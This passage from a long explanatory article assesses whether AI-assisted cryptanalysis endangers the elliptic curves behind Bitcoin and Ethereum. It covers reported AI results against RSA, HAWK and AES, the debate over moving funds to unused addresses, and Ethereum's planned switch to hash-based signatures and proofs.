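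On 16 October, Anthropic announced that Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. EconoTimes' *Claude AI Uncovers NSA Curve Mystery, Sparks Satoshi Debate* (2026) connected this finding with the decision by Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, to use a different curve, secp256k1. That curve has no such seed, so the finding does not concern it directly. The finding also does not help anyone calculate a private key on NIST's curves, and if anything it makes those curves a little more trustworthy.

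September's factoring records are closer to an attack. Hall (2026) reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in a viral post early that month. On 19 September the security engineer Stephen Weis went ten digits further. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives a 270-digit number and its two prime factors, and says only that he factored it "with Claude".

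According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 chips working at once. MIT Technology Review made the same point in its explainer on the November rumours. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Claude helped coordinate computing capacity and did not discover a new algorithm.

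So the record shows that an engineer with an AI model can now run a very demanding known attack without a large team of specialists. It provides little evidence about whether AI can find better attacks. Ordinary RSA keys have 2048 bits, which NIST rates at 112 bits of security, while Cook calculates 74 for RSA-260. Factoring a 2048-bit key by the same methods would take about 2^38 (nearly 300 billion) times as much work.

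Google DeepMind's early November results did involve new ideas. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and, separately, to factor such keys. NIST stopped allowing signatures with keys of that size after 2013, though some old equipment still uses them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

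This clearly weakens RSA, which experts had studied for almost 50 years, so a lack of earlier attention can't explain it. But better algorithms had been weakening RSA all along. An AI system that speeds up a line of attack with a long history of improvements has not shown that it can start one where none exists, which it would have to do against secp256k1.

### One model, two kinds of target

A better test of the argument from structure came in July, when Anthropic tried the same model on HAWK and AES. HAWK is a lattice scheme with a lot of algebraic structure. AES is a cipher that scrambles its input in repeated rounds, which makes it more like a hash function.

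Claude weakened HAWK far more than AES. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude made an attack on AES 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits, compared with 26 bits for HAWK. The AES attack works only against a version with seven rounds, whereas real AES-128 has ten. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls both findings substantial research advances and says that neither affects any production system. Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the two results are "very different in quality".

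Drake would predict this pattern, but the comparison is flawed because cryptographers have attacked AES for more than 25 years and HAWK for only a few. An expert quoted in Page's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems* estimates that each post-quantum candidate gets serious scrutiny from only a few dozen people worldwide. In her view, Claude's success after two years of expert review mainly shows how little review there had been. She also notes that the attack on HAWK combined existing tools. On her account, the attack succeeded because few people had examined HAWK closely, and elliptic curves have had far more attention.

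Other results from the summer have the same limitation. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests on which AI models found a previously unknown attack on the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof of the scheme KINDI. Both designs are little known. The benchmark's developers call its results "an early snapshot of a fast-moving frontier", and Schneier calls the subject "definitely something to watch".

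### "No evidence whatsoever"

Lindell replied to Drake on 8 October, calling the argument "a really bad take" that had spread too far to ignore. Torpey reports that Lindell saw "no evidence whatsoever" of a break in hardness assumptions that have stood for decades, such as those behind elliptic curves. Lindell wrote that going from AI doing "amazing math" to elliptic curves being in danger "has no logical basis whatsoever." A model's ability to prove theorems does not by itself show that a problem thought to be hard is easy.

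No published work up to mid-November contradicts what he said about the evidence, but his point about logic is harder to accept in full. The chance that AI breaks ECDSA by a given date is the chance that a fast classical algorithm exists, multiplied by the chance that AI finds it in time if it does. Progress in AI mathematics raises the second probability but doesn't affect whether the algorithm exists. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that such an algorithm exists should never put the chance of a break above 5%, however capable the models become.

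Drake's appeal to overturned beliefs could affect the first number if it showed that experts are often wrong about such questions, but the examples are mixed. Pimpale cites Claude Fable's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns when one formula built from polynomials can undo another. A single counterexample refuted it, much as a single algorithm would refute the belief that discrete logarithms are hard. But many specialists had already doubted the conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, which Newsroom America lists among the achievements that made the November rumours credible, proved true, as most mathematicians expected. Its proof gives no new way to attack cryptography, since researchers had long assumed it was true when they designed and analysed algorithms.

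Rob Hamilton, who runs the Bitcoin custody firm AnchorWatch, objected that the recent breakthroughs had answered well-defined questions without weakening hardness assumptions in general. He wanted to see meaningful progress in mathematics related to ECDSA, and asked which open problems, other than P versus NP and the discrete logarithm, would break it if solved.

Cryptographers haven't always known in advance which mathematics would break their schemes. SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, relied on relationships between elliptic curves, a different problem from the discrete logarithm. In 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced it to a further round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 without cryptography in mind. An AI model would probably be good at finding forgotten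 theorems that apply to a problem, because it has been trained on far more of the literature than any person has read.

Several people have also questioned how reassuring it is that no one has published an attack. Forty years of failure show that a shortcut is hard for human experts to find, given how many of them were looking and the tools they had. If AI can now do in a week what used to take years, those forty years make up a shrinking share of the total search. A company that found an attack might also keep it secret. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December confirms that AI companies withhold methods of this kind.

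Drake suspected that the near-absence of cryptography from OpenAI's October release was deliberate. "Backroom interventionism is my base case," he wrote, adding that he had seen the US government censor academic work on quantum attacks.

Drake was reading a lot into the companies' silence. Companies that tried to break elliptic curves and failed would probably also have published nothing. The silence is therefore weak evidence of danger, just as Drake's defenders say it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thought there was a 1% chance that a laboratory had an attack, and that a laboratory would certainly stay silent if it had one and would stay silent 90% of the time if it didn't. The silence should then raise that person's estimate to about 1.1%.

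Another reason Lindell objected to the tone was that a general break of public-key cryptography would reach far beyond Bitcoin, letting criminals impersonate banks' websites and pass off malware as operating system updates. He thought it was fear-mongering to raise that prospect with "zero evidence". Adam Back, the cryptographer who heads the Bitcoin company Blockstream, called Drake's post a "fud-burger", from the initials of "fear, uncertainty and doubt".

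Ben-Sasson (2026) is less dismissive. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, he sees no immediate threat but thinks the world must not ignore AI's progress. He wrote in December, when he had more evidence than Lindell had. His company, StarkWare, builds its products on hash functions, so he stands to gain if the industry moves away from elliptic curves.

According to daily.dev, Green and Valsorda have a public bet on which of two methods for agreeing on keys will be broken first by the end of 2040. One is ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version of NIST's lattice standard, and the other is X25519, a widely used elliptic-curve method. The loser gives $5,000 to charity. Green is betting that better mathematics will break ML-KEM-768, and Valsorda is betting that quantum computers will break X25519. Neither has made a classical attack on elliptic curves his main scenario.

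## Would moving funds to unused addresses protect them?

Moving rarely spent savings to an unused address protects them well against the week-long attack that Drake assumed in October. But much of Ethereum depends on keys that owners must keep using to sign, so they can't keep the corresponding public keys hidden.

### The routine, and who should start

In bunker mode, a holder moves all their funds to an unused address and leaves them there. After any payment, the holder moves the remainder to another unused address. According to Wise, Drake wanted that transfer to be in the same block (a batch of transactions that the network records together) as the payment.

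Wise was unimpressed, because Bitcoin users have heard this advice since 2008. Satoshi Nakamoto recommended a new key pair for every transaction so that outsiders couldn't link payments to one owner. Many large companies ignore this advice. Babbush and colleagues link some of the largest exposed bitcoin holdings to Binance, Robinhood and Bitfinex. Drake named the same three companies in October. An exchange that uses a fixed address doesn't have to keep getting new ones approved. A fixed address also reduces fees and makes it easier to prove that the exchange holds its customers' coins.

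The largest holders have good reason to move their funds first, because a thief would presumably start with the most valuable keys. If each key took a week to break, the 1,000 richest Ethereum accounts would take 19 years. But with the attacks known today, later keys take less work than the first. A new attack with the same property could break all 1,000 in about 32 weeks, so small holders can't count on a long wait before a thief reaches them.

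Wise reports that Drake also expected Nakamoto's untouched coins to draw the first attacks away from smaller investors. This is doubtful because coins from Bitcoin's first years are mostly held in lots of 50, each with its own key, whereas a single exchange address can hold tens of thousands.

By 3 December Drake had narrowed his advice. He told Binance to empty two exposed bitcoin addresses "ASAP", according to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the news site Unchained. He said custodians, the companies that hold coins for others, should take 8 to 12 weeks and change addresses each time they spend, and that holders with less than $10 million need not act.

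The slow schedule fits the attack he had in mind. He guessed that AI-aided mathematics had cut the security of secp256k1 from 128 bits to about 85, though he called his figures "speculative best guesses" and nobody had confirmed the attack. At 10^18 steps a second, the 2^85 steps needed to break one key would take more than a year, so a custodian would have time to spend three months moving funds.

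Rushing to move funds would add risks. A company that moves billions of dollars in an afternoon has little time to check addresses. If everyone moves funds at once, transactions also wait longer to be processed, so the keys of people paying from hidden addresses stay exposed for longer.

### Alice's 100 ether

Suppose Alice keeps 100 ether at address A, which she has used for years. She moves it all to a fresh address, B. Some months later she pays Bob 5 ether from B and sweeps the other 95 to a fresh address, C. Leaving aside fees, an observer sees the following:

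| Stage | What an observer can see | Alice's ether behind a visible key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | A's public key and balance | 100 |
| After the move to B | The transfer, and a hash of B's public key | 0 |
| Payment and sweep pending | B's public key, calculated from her signatures | 100 |
| Payment and sweep recorded | B's public key, with no money behind it, and a hash of C's | 0 |

Moving funds out of A reveals nothing new, because A's public key was already known. The danger comes in the third stage, when Alice has broadcast her signatures but the network hasn't recorded the transactions. During that short time, anyone watching the queue can calculate B's public key while B still holds all 100 ether, including the 95 she isn't spending.

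Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and Babbush and colleagues say most transactions go through in less than a minute. An attack that takes a week would have to become about 10,000 times faster to finish within a minute. But if Alice forgets the sweep, the 95 ether stays at an address whose public key is exposed until she remembers, and Drake's attacker could take it after a week.

Alice can also avoid the public queue by using a service that passes transactions privately to the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks. Outsiders would then normally see B's key only after B is empty, but she has to trust the service and the companies not to leak or misuse her signatures.

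The extra transfer would cost about 8 cents at the network fee and ether price that Basis Desk displayed on 3 December. Moving everything else in the account is harder, because Alice has to move each kind of token separately and may have to repay a loan or close a deposit first. Anyone who later pays A or B out of habit will be sending money to an address whose key is exposed.

She also does not gain the privacy that Nakamoto wanted. The transfers from A to B and from B to C are public, and anyone who sees 95 ether move right after a payment of 5 can easily guess that B and C have the same owner.

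Alice's 100 ether was worth about $158,000 on 3 December, far below Drake's $10 million threshold, so under his later advice she could have skipped these steps.

### New addresses that hide nothing

Moving funds to an unused Bitcoin address doesn't protect them if the address uses Taproot, Bitcoin's most recent standard type, which puts a public key on the blockchain as soon as money arrives. Taproot addresses begin with "bc1p", and according to Babbush and colleagues, Taproot accounted for more than a fifth of Bitcoin transactions in 2025. Bitcoin users who want the protection of an unused address need an older type, such as those that begin with "bc1q".

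Using one key on several networks causes a similar problem. Many people have the same address on Ethereum and on its rollups, because the same private key works on all of them. If Alice signs a payment from B on a rollup, she reveals the public key for her ether on Ethereum too, even though B has never sent anything there.

Most wallets also derive all their keys from a single secret. A user can let a portfolio tracker monitor every address by giving it an "extended public key", from which the tracker calculates the public keys of addresses the user hasn't used yet. Anyone who steals the tracker's records can get those public keys too. If they also break the private key for one of those addresses, they may be able to calculate the others. That would expose both B and C, however carefully Alice moved her funds.

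### Bitcoin and Ethereum are vulnerable at different times

Keeping the public key hidden between payments is easier on Bitcoin than on Ethereum, because the same transaction can make a payment and send the change to a new address. The owner only has to make sure that the transaction spends everything at the old address, including any separate deposits.

An Ethereum account can't change its key because its address is derived from that key. Alice can get a new key only by abandoning the account, along with any reputation or voting record attached to the address. Babbush and colleagues say the resulting exposure "cannot be mitigated by user behavior", which seems to conflict with the advice their co-author Drake gave half a year later. But they acknowledge in the same paper that Ethereum users can switch addresses. Alice can protect her ether by moving it out of A, although she can't hide A's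 key again.

Pending payments are more at risk on Bitcoin than on Ethereum. Bitcoin's blocks are ten minutes apart on average, but the gaps vary a lot, and at busy times a payment can wait for days. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer that broke keys in nine minutes would have just under a 41% chance of stealing a pending bitcoin payment, even with no congestion. They think the first such machines would be unlikely to steal pending payments on Ethereum.

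A thief could also prolong the wait by flooding the queue with transactions that offer high fees. Once the thief has the key, the thief and the owner can keep raising their fees to get their own version of the payment recorded. The thief is bidding with the owner's money and has no reason to stop, so the owner might have to offer nearly the whole sum as a fee to keep the thief from taking it.

### How much money is exposed?

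Stone reported on 24 October that Rafael Schultze-Kraft, a co-founder of the data firm Glassnode, had counted about 6.26 million bitcoin at addresses whose public keys are visible, or roughly 31% of the supply. About 4.33 million of these coins are exposed because their owners received money at an address they had already spent from. Another 1.94 million are at types of address that show the key from the start, including about 1.71 million in very old ones.

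The exposed share was 24.8% in early 2021. Taproot came into use later that year, but it can't explain much of the rise, because all but about 0.2 million of the coins exposed by address type are in the very old addresses. Most of the rise must come from address reuse, which owners could have avoided.

In their March paper, Babbush and colleagues estimated a somewhat higher total of about 6.9 million bitcoin. They searched public blockchain data for addresses that had spent bitcoin and still held some, then added all coins at address types that reveal public keys when they receive funds. They also treated certain complex spending conditions as fully exposed once anyone had used them, which may overstate the total slightly.

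Some of these coins can't be moved because their owners have died or lost their keys. The paper estimates that up to 2.3 million exposed bitcoin are dormant. Subtracting those from Glassnode's total leaves about 4 million that living owners could hide by moving them. They were worth about $220 billion at the price on 3 December.

No comparable count covers every Ethereum account. The March paper looked only at the 1,000 ordinary accounts with the most ether and found about 20.5 million ether, roughly a sixth of the supply, in those that had sent at least one transaction. Millions of smaller accounts would add to this. The paper also estimated how much depends on other exposed keys, and bunker mode can do much less about those:

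| What is at risk on Ethereum | Estimate, early 2026 | Could bunker mode help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed accounts among the 1,000 richest | 20.5 million ether | Yes, if owners abandon the accounts |
| Contracts with an administrator, among the 500 richest | 2.5 million ether | Only until the administrator next signs |
| Stablecoins and other tokenised assets | About $200 billion | Only until the issuer next signs |
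| Validators' deposits | 37 million ether | No |
| A selection of large rollups and bridges | 15 million ether | Mostly not |

The researchers made these estimates with quantum computers in mind. Someone with a classical attack could see the same public keys, but the attack might be too slow to break many of them.

### Keys that have to keep signing

An exchange can move its long-term reserves to fresh addresses, but it also needs "hot wallets", online accounts that sign customers' withdrawals all day. It could limit losses from a theft by keeping little money in them. Babbush and colleagues warn that such a theft could still cause a panic if customers began to doubt the rest of the reserves.

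Some keys matter for the actions they authorize rather than the money they hold. A contract's administrator may be able to rewrite its code or withdraw its funds. An administrator who rarely acts could transfer control to an unused address after each signature, as Alice does with her ether. This would not work for the services that supply contracts with market prices, because they constantly sign new data. Someone who stole one of their keys could report a false price and cause lending contracts to sell borrowers' collateral.

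Bridges have a similar weakness. They lock coins on one network and issue substitutes for them on another, and a group of key holders often controls this process. A thief who got enough of the group's keys could take the locked coins and leave the substitutes worthless, including those moved to unused addresses.

Stablecoin holders depend on someone else's key in the same way. Stablecoins are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually at one dollar each. If a thief used the issuer's key to create billions of new tokens, Alice's tokens would lose value even though nobody had touched her account.

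Validators can't hide their public keys, because the keys enter a public register when validators deposit their ether, before they have signed any votes. To change keys, a validator has to go through a lengthy withdrawal and deposit again, which puts the new key in the register too.

Someone who controlled validators with more than a third of all staked ether could stop the network from finalising transactions. With more than two thirds, they could finalise conflicting versions of the ledger. The money in Alice's bunker exists only as an entry in that ledger, so it depends on the validators' keys as well as her own.

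The large number of validators, about a million, offers some protection. By the March paper's estimate, an attacker with 20 early quantum computers would need more than nine months to break the keys of two thirds of them. Targeting the few large staking pools that manage many validators could be much faster.

Basis Desk reports that Drake considered Ethereum's other curves more exposed than secp256k1. He named BLS12-381, which validators use, and BN254, which contracts use to check certain cryptographic proofs. If he is right, bunker mode protects only the strongest of the three curves.

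### What can go wrong in a move

Buterin told people not to rush, and said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. A hurried owner can copy the wrong address, lose the backup of a new wallet, or download a fake wallet. Thieves could also exploit the urgency without breaking any cryptography, since a message urging people to "enter bunker mode now" would make a convincing scam.

Bunker mode also rules out a common safety check, in which owners test a new wallet by sending it a small sum and then sending that sum back. The return payment needs a signature, so the address would no longer be fresh. Owners can instead erase the wallet, restore it from the backup and see whether the same address appears, but fewer people know how to do that.

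The risk grows with the number of moves. If each move has a 0.1% chance of losing everything, someone who moves once and never spends takes only that risk, while someone who also makes a payment every month needs 13 moves in the first year, for a total risk of about 1.3%. For that person, bunker mode makes sense only if the chance of a thief breaking their key within the year is above 1.3%. Bunker mode suits long-term savers much better than people who spend regularly from their accounts.

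Drake's December advice partly answers Buterin's objection. Custodians have staff who routinely move large sums, and most people likely to make a beginner's mistake have less than $10 million. But those small holders would remain exposed, relying on thieves to go after richer targets first.

### Should networks act instead of users?

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, at first called Drake's warning sober. He later rejected what he called "doomerism" and argued that networks, rather than their users, have to act. According to Stone, his main objection to the remedy is that moving coins protects them only until they are moved again.

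Qureshi proposed a "cryptographic recovery mode", in which networks would add a hash-based backup signature in advance and switch to it if ECDSA were broken. This would suit people who need to spend, and it would not require everyone to keep changing addresses. However, Alice can start bunker mode today, while a recovery mode needs thousands of participants to agree on new rules. Bunker mode could protect large savings until the backup is ready.

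Someone would also have to decide when ECDSA had been broken. The first sign might be a few thefts whose victims insist they never revealed their keys, but victims of ordinary thefts say that too. Babbush and colleagues expect a similar problem with quantum computers, since people might learn that one exists from stolen coins before anyone announces it. Thieves could take a great deal if the network switched too late, while switching on a false alarm would disrupt every payment needlessly.

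Even if an unused address kept coins perfectly safe from theft, it couldn't protect their price. On a podcast in October, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described a thief who uses AI to empty Nakamoto's wallet, bets on a fall in bitcoin and then tells the world. Such a thief could profit from the panic as well as from the stolen coins. After a comparable attack on Ethereum, someone who had moved their coins to an unused address would still have them all, but the coins might be worth very little, so that person also depends on other people's security.

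Drake said in October that moving funds out safely would require post-AI cryptography, and by December he expected hash-based signatures to be ready for wallets and contracts within months. But under the present rules, the owner of an ordinary Ethereum account must sign with ECDSA one last time to move the money to a new kind of account. If by then an attack takes less time than a payment, a thief could use that signature to take everything, unless the network's rules accept some other proof of ownership.

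## What would Ethereum put in place of elliptic curves, and how soon?

Ethereum's researchers plan to replace elliptic curves with hash functions. Accounts and validators would sign with hash-based signatures, and hash-based commitments would replace KZG in protecting the data that rollups post. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026), Drake published the plan as "lean Ethereum" on 31 July 2025. That was more than a year before his warning about AI, and quantum computers were then the main worry. The live network uses none of it yet. The main pieces need hard forks, which are changes to a blockchain's rules that every participating computer must adopt.

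### Why hashes rather than lattices?

Latt-based signatures were the obvious alternative, and their size is no disadvantage. CryptoSlate puts signatures made with ML-DSA, NIST's lattice standard, at 2 to 3 kilobytes. In *EIP-8288*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, Buterin and Coratger (2026) give the same range for the hash-based signatures now under discussion, and say that lattice-based ones take about as much work to check. Signatures made with Falcon, another lattice scheme that the Ethereum Foundation has considered, are only about 670 bytes.

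The main argument for hash-based signatures is that they rely on fewer assumptions than lattice-based ones. Nearly every signature scheme begins by hashing the message, so a lattice scheme needs both a secure hash function and a hard lattice problem. A hash-based scheme needs only the hash function. Ethereum already depends on one to secure its ledger, and if that function failed, the network would be in serious trouble whichever signatures it used. Choosing hash-based signatures therefore adds little risk. Buterin's October forecast about lattices and the weakness that Claude found in HAWK made relying on lattice problems look riskier.

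Sreeram Kannan, head of the company Eigen Labs, gave a similar reason in August. According to COIN360, he said there are fewer known ways to attack long-established hash-based systems than the other post-quantum candidates. He also expected hash-based systems to reach users sooner because researchers have studied them for years.

Some people still consider the question open. The algebraic structure that makes people worry about lattices may also make it easier to merge many signatures into one, which hash-based signatures can't do directly. Researchers were still discussing lattice-based merging on the forum ethresear.ch in August 2026, and a September thread there was titled "Lattice or Hash-Based: One Question, Two Right Answers".

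The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* warns that later research could weaken a signature scheme chosen too early, and recommends letting each account change its scheme as knowledge improves. Validators have less room to experiment because they all have to check one another's votes.

### How to sign with a hash function

A hash-based signature relies on a hash function being easy to apply but infeasible to undo. Suppose Alice picks a secret random value, hashes it 15 times in a row, and publishes only the last result. To sign the number 3, she reveals the value she got after three hashes. Bob hashes it another 12 times and checks that the result matches the published value. Only someone who knew an earlier value in the chain could have produced the one Alice revealed.

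One chain isn't enough, because Eve can also hash forwards. If Alice signs 3, Eve can hash her value twice more and claim that Alice signed 5. A second chain fixes this if the two signed numbers must add up to a fixed total, say 15. Alice now signs the pair (3, 12). To turn this into (5, 10), Eve would have to move two steps forward on the first chain, which is easy, and two steps back on the second, which means reversing the hash. Alice's wallet can meet the required total by adding a random number to the message and hashing again until the digits add up to it.

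Real schemes use more chains. A 256-bit message hash can be split into 64 digits from 0 to 15, so a simple design would use 64 chains and reveal one 32-byte value from each, for a total of 2,048 bytes. With longer chains, a signature needs fewer values but takes more hashing to check. Benedikt Wagner and Dmitry Khovratovich, two of the Foundation's cryptographers, discussed this trade-off between signature size and checking speed on the Zero Knowledge podcast.

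Such a key is safe for only one signature. If Alice signs (3, 12) and later (10, 5) with the same chains, Eve has the first chain from 3 onwards and the second from 5 onwards, so she can forge a signature on (8, 7).

To sign more than once, Alice prepares many one-time keys and combines them in a Merkle tree. Her wallet hashes the public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. The root is her long-term public key. Each signature contains a one-time signature and the neighbouring hashes along the path from that key to the root, so that Bob can confirm that the key belongs to her tree. Doubling the number of keys adds only one hash to the path, so a tree with about a million keys needs 20 hashes.

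The signer still has to remember which keys are used up. Ivezic points out that the published specification of XMSS, the best-known scheme of this type, warns that its security guarantees fail if a signer reuses a key. Reuse is a danger when a wallet runs on both a phone and a laptop, or when its owner restores it from an old backup.

Validators can keep track of used keys because the rules already limit them to one vote per slot, the 12-second period in which the network adds a block. The planned scheme for validators, leanXMSS, uses the next key in line for each vote. For accounts, Buterin and Coratger propose leanSPHINCS, which doesn't require the wallet to remember which keys it has used. Schemes of this type have so many keys that the wallet can pick one in a random-looking way for each message, and the keys at the bottom of the tree tolerate occasional reuse.

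The cost is in bytes:

| Signature | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| ECDSA, for accounts today | 65 bytes |
| BLS, for validators today | 96 bytes |
| leanXMSS, planned for validators | 1,200 to 3,000 bytes |
| Hash-based signatures proposed for accounts | 2,000 to 3,000 bytes |

The range for leanXMSS reflects different settings. Ivezic uses the higher figure, while *EIP-8292* (Shukla, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1.17 KiB (1,200 bytes) for the version developers were testing in June. An account signature would be 30 to 45 times as large as an ECDSA signature.

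### One proof in place of a thousand signatures

Signature size matters most for validators, because BLS can merge the signatures from a thousand votes for the same block into one 96-byte signature, the same size as the signature on a single vote. Hash-based signatures can't be merged this way because they can't be added together like points on a curve.

The planned solution is a succinct proof. Someone with a powerful computer checks all the signatures and publishes a short piece of data proving that the checks succeeded. Everyone else can then verify that data instead of the signatures.

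The checking happens inside leanVM, a very simple virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that produces a proof of what it calculated. It records every step in a large table, and the prover turns the table's columns into polynomials, which are formulas such as 4x³ + 2x + 7. The machine's rules become equations between these polynomials, and the equations hold everywhere only if every step was correct.

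This helps because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values of x. Suppose an equation involves polynomials of degree 1,000 and x can take a trillion values. If even one step in the table is wrong, the equation holds for at most 1,000 of those values. A verifier who tests one random value therefore has at most a one in a billion chance of missing the error, and real systems make that chance far smaller.

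The prover must not be able to change the table after learning which value the verifier will test. So the prover first commits to the data with a Merkle tree, and the test values come from hashing that commitment. The verifier also needs to know that the committed data comes from polynomials of low degree, because the argument that two different polynomials agree in few places depends on it.

WHIR, a method published in 2025, handles this last check. The prover opens a small number of places in the tree, and verification takes from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, according to *WHIR for Ethereum*. WHIR is a polynomial commitment scheme, or PCS, which is where leanPCS, one of Ethereum's "lean" tools, gets its name. KZG is also a PCS, but it is built on an elliptic curve. Skatharoudis (2026) explains in *SoK* that hash-based schemes, unlike KZG, need no jointly created secret and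 assume only that nobody can find collisions in the hash function.

Shukla and colleagues report how large the proofs are for batches of validators' votes. The middle column gives the size of the same signatures without a proof, at 1.17 KiB each:

| Signatures | Sent separately | One proof |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 146 KiB | 185 KiB |
| 250 | 293 KiB | 194 KiB |
| 500 | 585 KiB | 206 KiB |
| 1,000 | 1,170 KiB | 227 KiB |

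For small batches, the proof is larger than the signatures it replaces. For a thousand signatures, it is about a fifth of their combined size, and the savings keep growing with larger batches because the proof's size barely increases. The proof is still around 2,400 times the size of the merged BLS signatures that validators use now.

### How account signatures would share a proof

EIP-8288 would apply the same idea to ordinary payments. Each transaction would include a 96-byte note with the signature type, the hash of what the sender signed and the sender's public key. The signature would be sent alongside the transaction instead of inside it.

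A computer on the network that receives all three transactions checks their signatures and makes one proof that all three signatures exist. It passes on the transactions with that proof and drops the signatures. Computers would do this once a second, merging the proofs they receive from others. Merging works because checking a proof is a calculation, so leanVM can prove that it checked another proof. *Recursive-STARK-based bandwidth-efficient mempool* describes how the builder, who assembles the next block, can combine overlapping batches and leave out transactions that are no longer valid. The finished block comes with one proof that covers all of its transactions' signatures.

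Ethereum charges for computation and storage in units called gas. Buterin and Coratger estimate that checking one hash-based signature directly would take 150,000 to 200,000 gas. Under their proposal, the sender would pay 3,000 for the check and 30,000 towards the block's proof, about a fifth as much. That total of 33,000 gas is still more than the 21,000 that an entire simple transfer of ether has traditionally cost.

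A proof also has to cover enough transactions to be worth making. The proposal lets computers forward plain signatures when they have only a few, since up to about a hundred signatures may take less space than a proof. It also favours one signature scheme, but people who prefer another could pay the full price of a direct check or make their own proof on their device before sending the transaction.

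### How an existing account would switch

Today the network accepts only an ECDSA signature from an ordinary account. A proposal called Frame Transactions, EIP-8141, would let code attached to an account define what counts as authorisation. *Frame Transactions* (Rejamong, 2026) explains that the proposal separates checking the sender, paying the fee and carrying out the transaction, so that a wallet developer can program each of them. Its sponsors proposed it for the Hegotá hard fork, and their *Hegota Headliner Proposal* gives the reason: "ECDSA will break; users can migrate".

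Alice would switch roughly as follows. Her wallet creates a leanSPHINCS key. She then signs with ECDSA one more time to attach code naming the new key to her account. For each later payment, the code checks the transaction for a note declaring a signature from that key, and the block's proof guarantees that the signature exists. EIP-8288 cannot work without EIP-8141, because the account's code has to read the note.

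Alice would keep her address and everything attached to it, including her tokens, loans and voting record, which she couldn't do under bunker mode. But the network must also stop accepting her old key. Ordinary accounts have been able to run contract code since May 2025, and the original ECDSA key has kept full control of them. If that didn't change, a thief who worked out her old key could bypass the new one.

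According to slides from the Ethereum Foundation, each account would choose whether to switch, but the changes for validators and data would apply to the whole network.

### New duties for validators

Validators would register leanXMSS keys in advance and later start voting with them. Making the proofs for their votes takes a lot of computation. Shukla and colleagues measured about 11 seconds to prove a batch of 1,000 signatures on a machine with two processor cores, nearly a whole slot, and 2.6 seconds with 16 cores. Ivezic counted 898,286 active validators in August. Each votes once every 32 slots, so the network must process about 28,000 votes, or 28 such batches, in each slot.

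Shukla and colleagues therefore propose a separate, voluntary role, called an aggregator, for people with powerful hardware. Everyone else would only have to check the finished proofs, which is quick. Drake is one of the ten people who signed the proposal.

The danger is that few people will volunteer as aggregators. Validators' votes pass through aggregators before reaching the block, so a small group of them could leave out votes or stall the network by going offline. The proposal relies on several aggregators as backup, and its backers have not decided whether to pay them.

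A flaw in leanVM could be worse, because anyone who made a valid-looking proof of a false statement could invent votes that validators never cast. Shukla and colleagues put leanVM's security against ordinary computers at about 124 bits, slightly below their target of 128. That gap matters little in practice, and longer hashes would close it. Programming errors are more worrying. Ivezic notes that in March the security firm OtterSec found the same serious mistake in six proof systems. The Foundation has a $20 million project to prove mathematically that its own cryptographic components work as intended.

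### A replacement for KZG

The network checks that rollup data is available by sampling it. The builder extends the data so that any half of the pieces is enough to recover the rest, and each validator asks for a few random pieces. If the builder hides more than half of them, each request will probably hit a missing piece, and the chance that 20 requests all succeed is less than one in a million.

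This works only if the builder extended the data correctly, which KZG commitments currently guarantee. In *LeanDA*, Meng, Wagner and colleagues tested a replacement in which the builder commits to the pieces with a Merkle tree and adds a leanVM proof that the extension is correct. Their best run on a desktop with an Intel Core i9 processor handled about 620 KiB of data a second from start to finish. At the start of 2026, Ethereum allowed up to 21 batches of 128 KiB in a block, so at that speed a full block would take a little over four seconds of its 12-second slot.

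The estimate is promising but leaves out most network delays. Meng and colleagues also used the Poseidon hash function, which the Foundation dropped that same month.

### Why Keccak-256?

The plan rests on one hash function, and for years the intended choice was Poseidon, which its designers built for use inside proofs. Poseidon calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime, as many proof systems do. Older hash functions work on individual bits, and a proof had to represent each bit separately. According to Ivezic, one step of a function like SHA-256 could take tens of thousands of equations, while Poseidon needed hundreds.

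But Poseidon was still fairly new, and the Foundation offered prizes to anyone who could weaken it. Nobody published a practical attack on a recommended version, but after two years of work there were still no reliable estimates of how much computation an attack would take. On 13 August 2026 Drake, who called the effort an eight-year, eight-figure rabbit hole, announced that the Foundation was giving up on using Poseidon on Ethereum's main network.

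Newer, faster proof systems made this possible. They calculate directly with bits, so older hash functions no longer slow proofs down as much. One prototype from June 2026, Flock, can prove 30,700 Keccak steps a second on a single core of a recent Apple laptop chip.

Drake also cited AI's recent successes against cryptography, but there is only limited evidence that AI weakens Poseidon itself. Ivezic notes that Anthropic tried Claude on Poseidon in July and improved the known attacks less than tenfold, about as much as for the much older SHA-1. The main argument against Poseidon was that nobody could say with confidence how strong it was.

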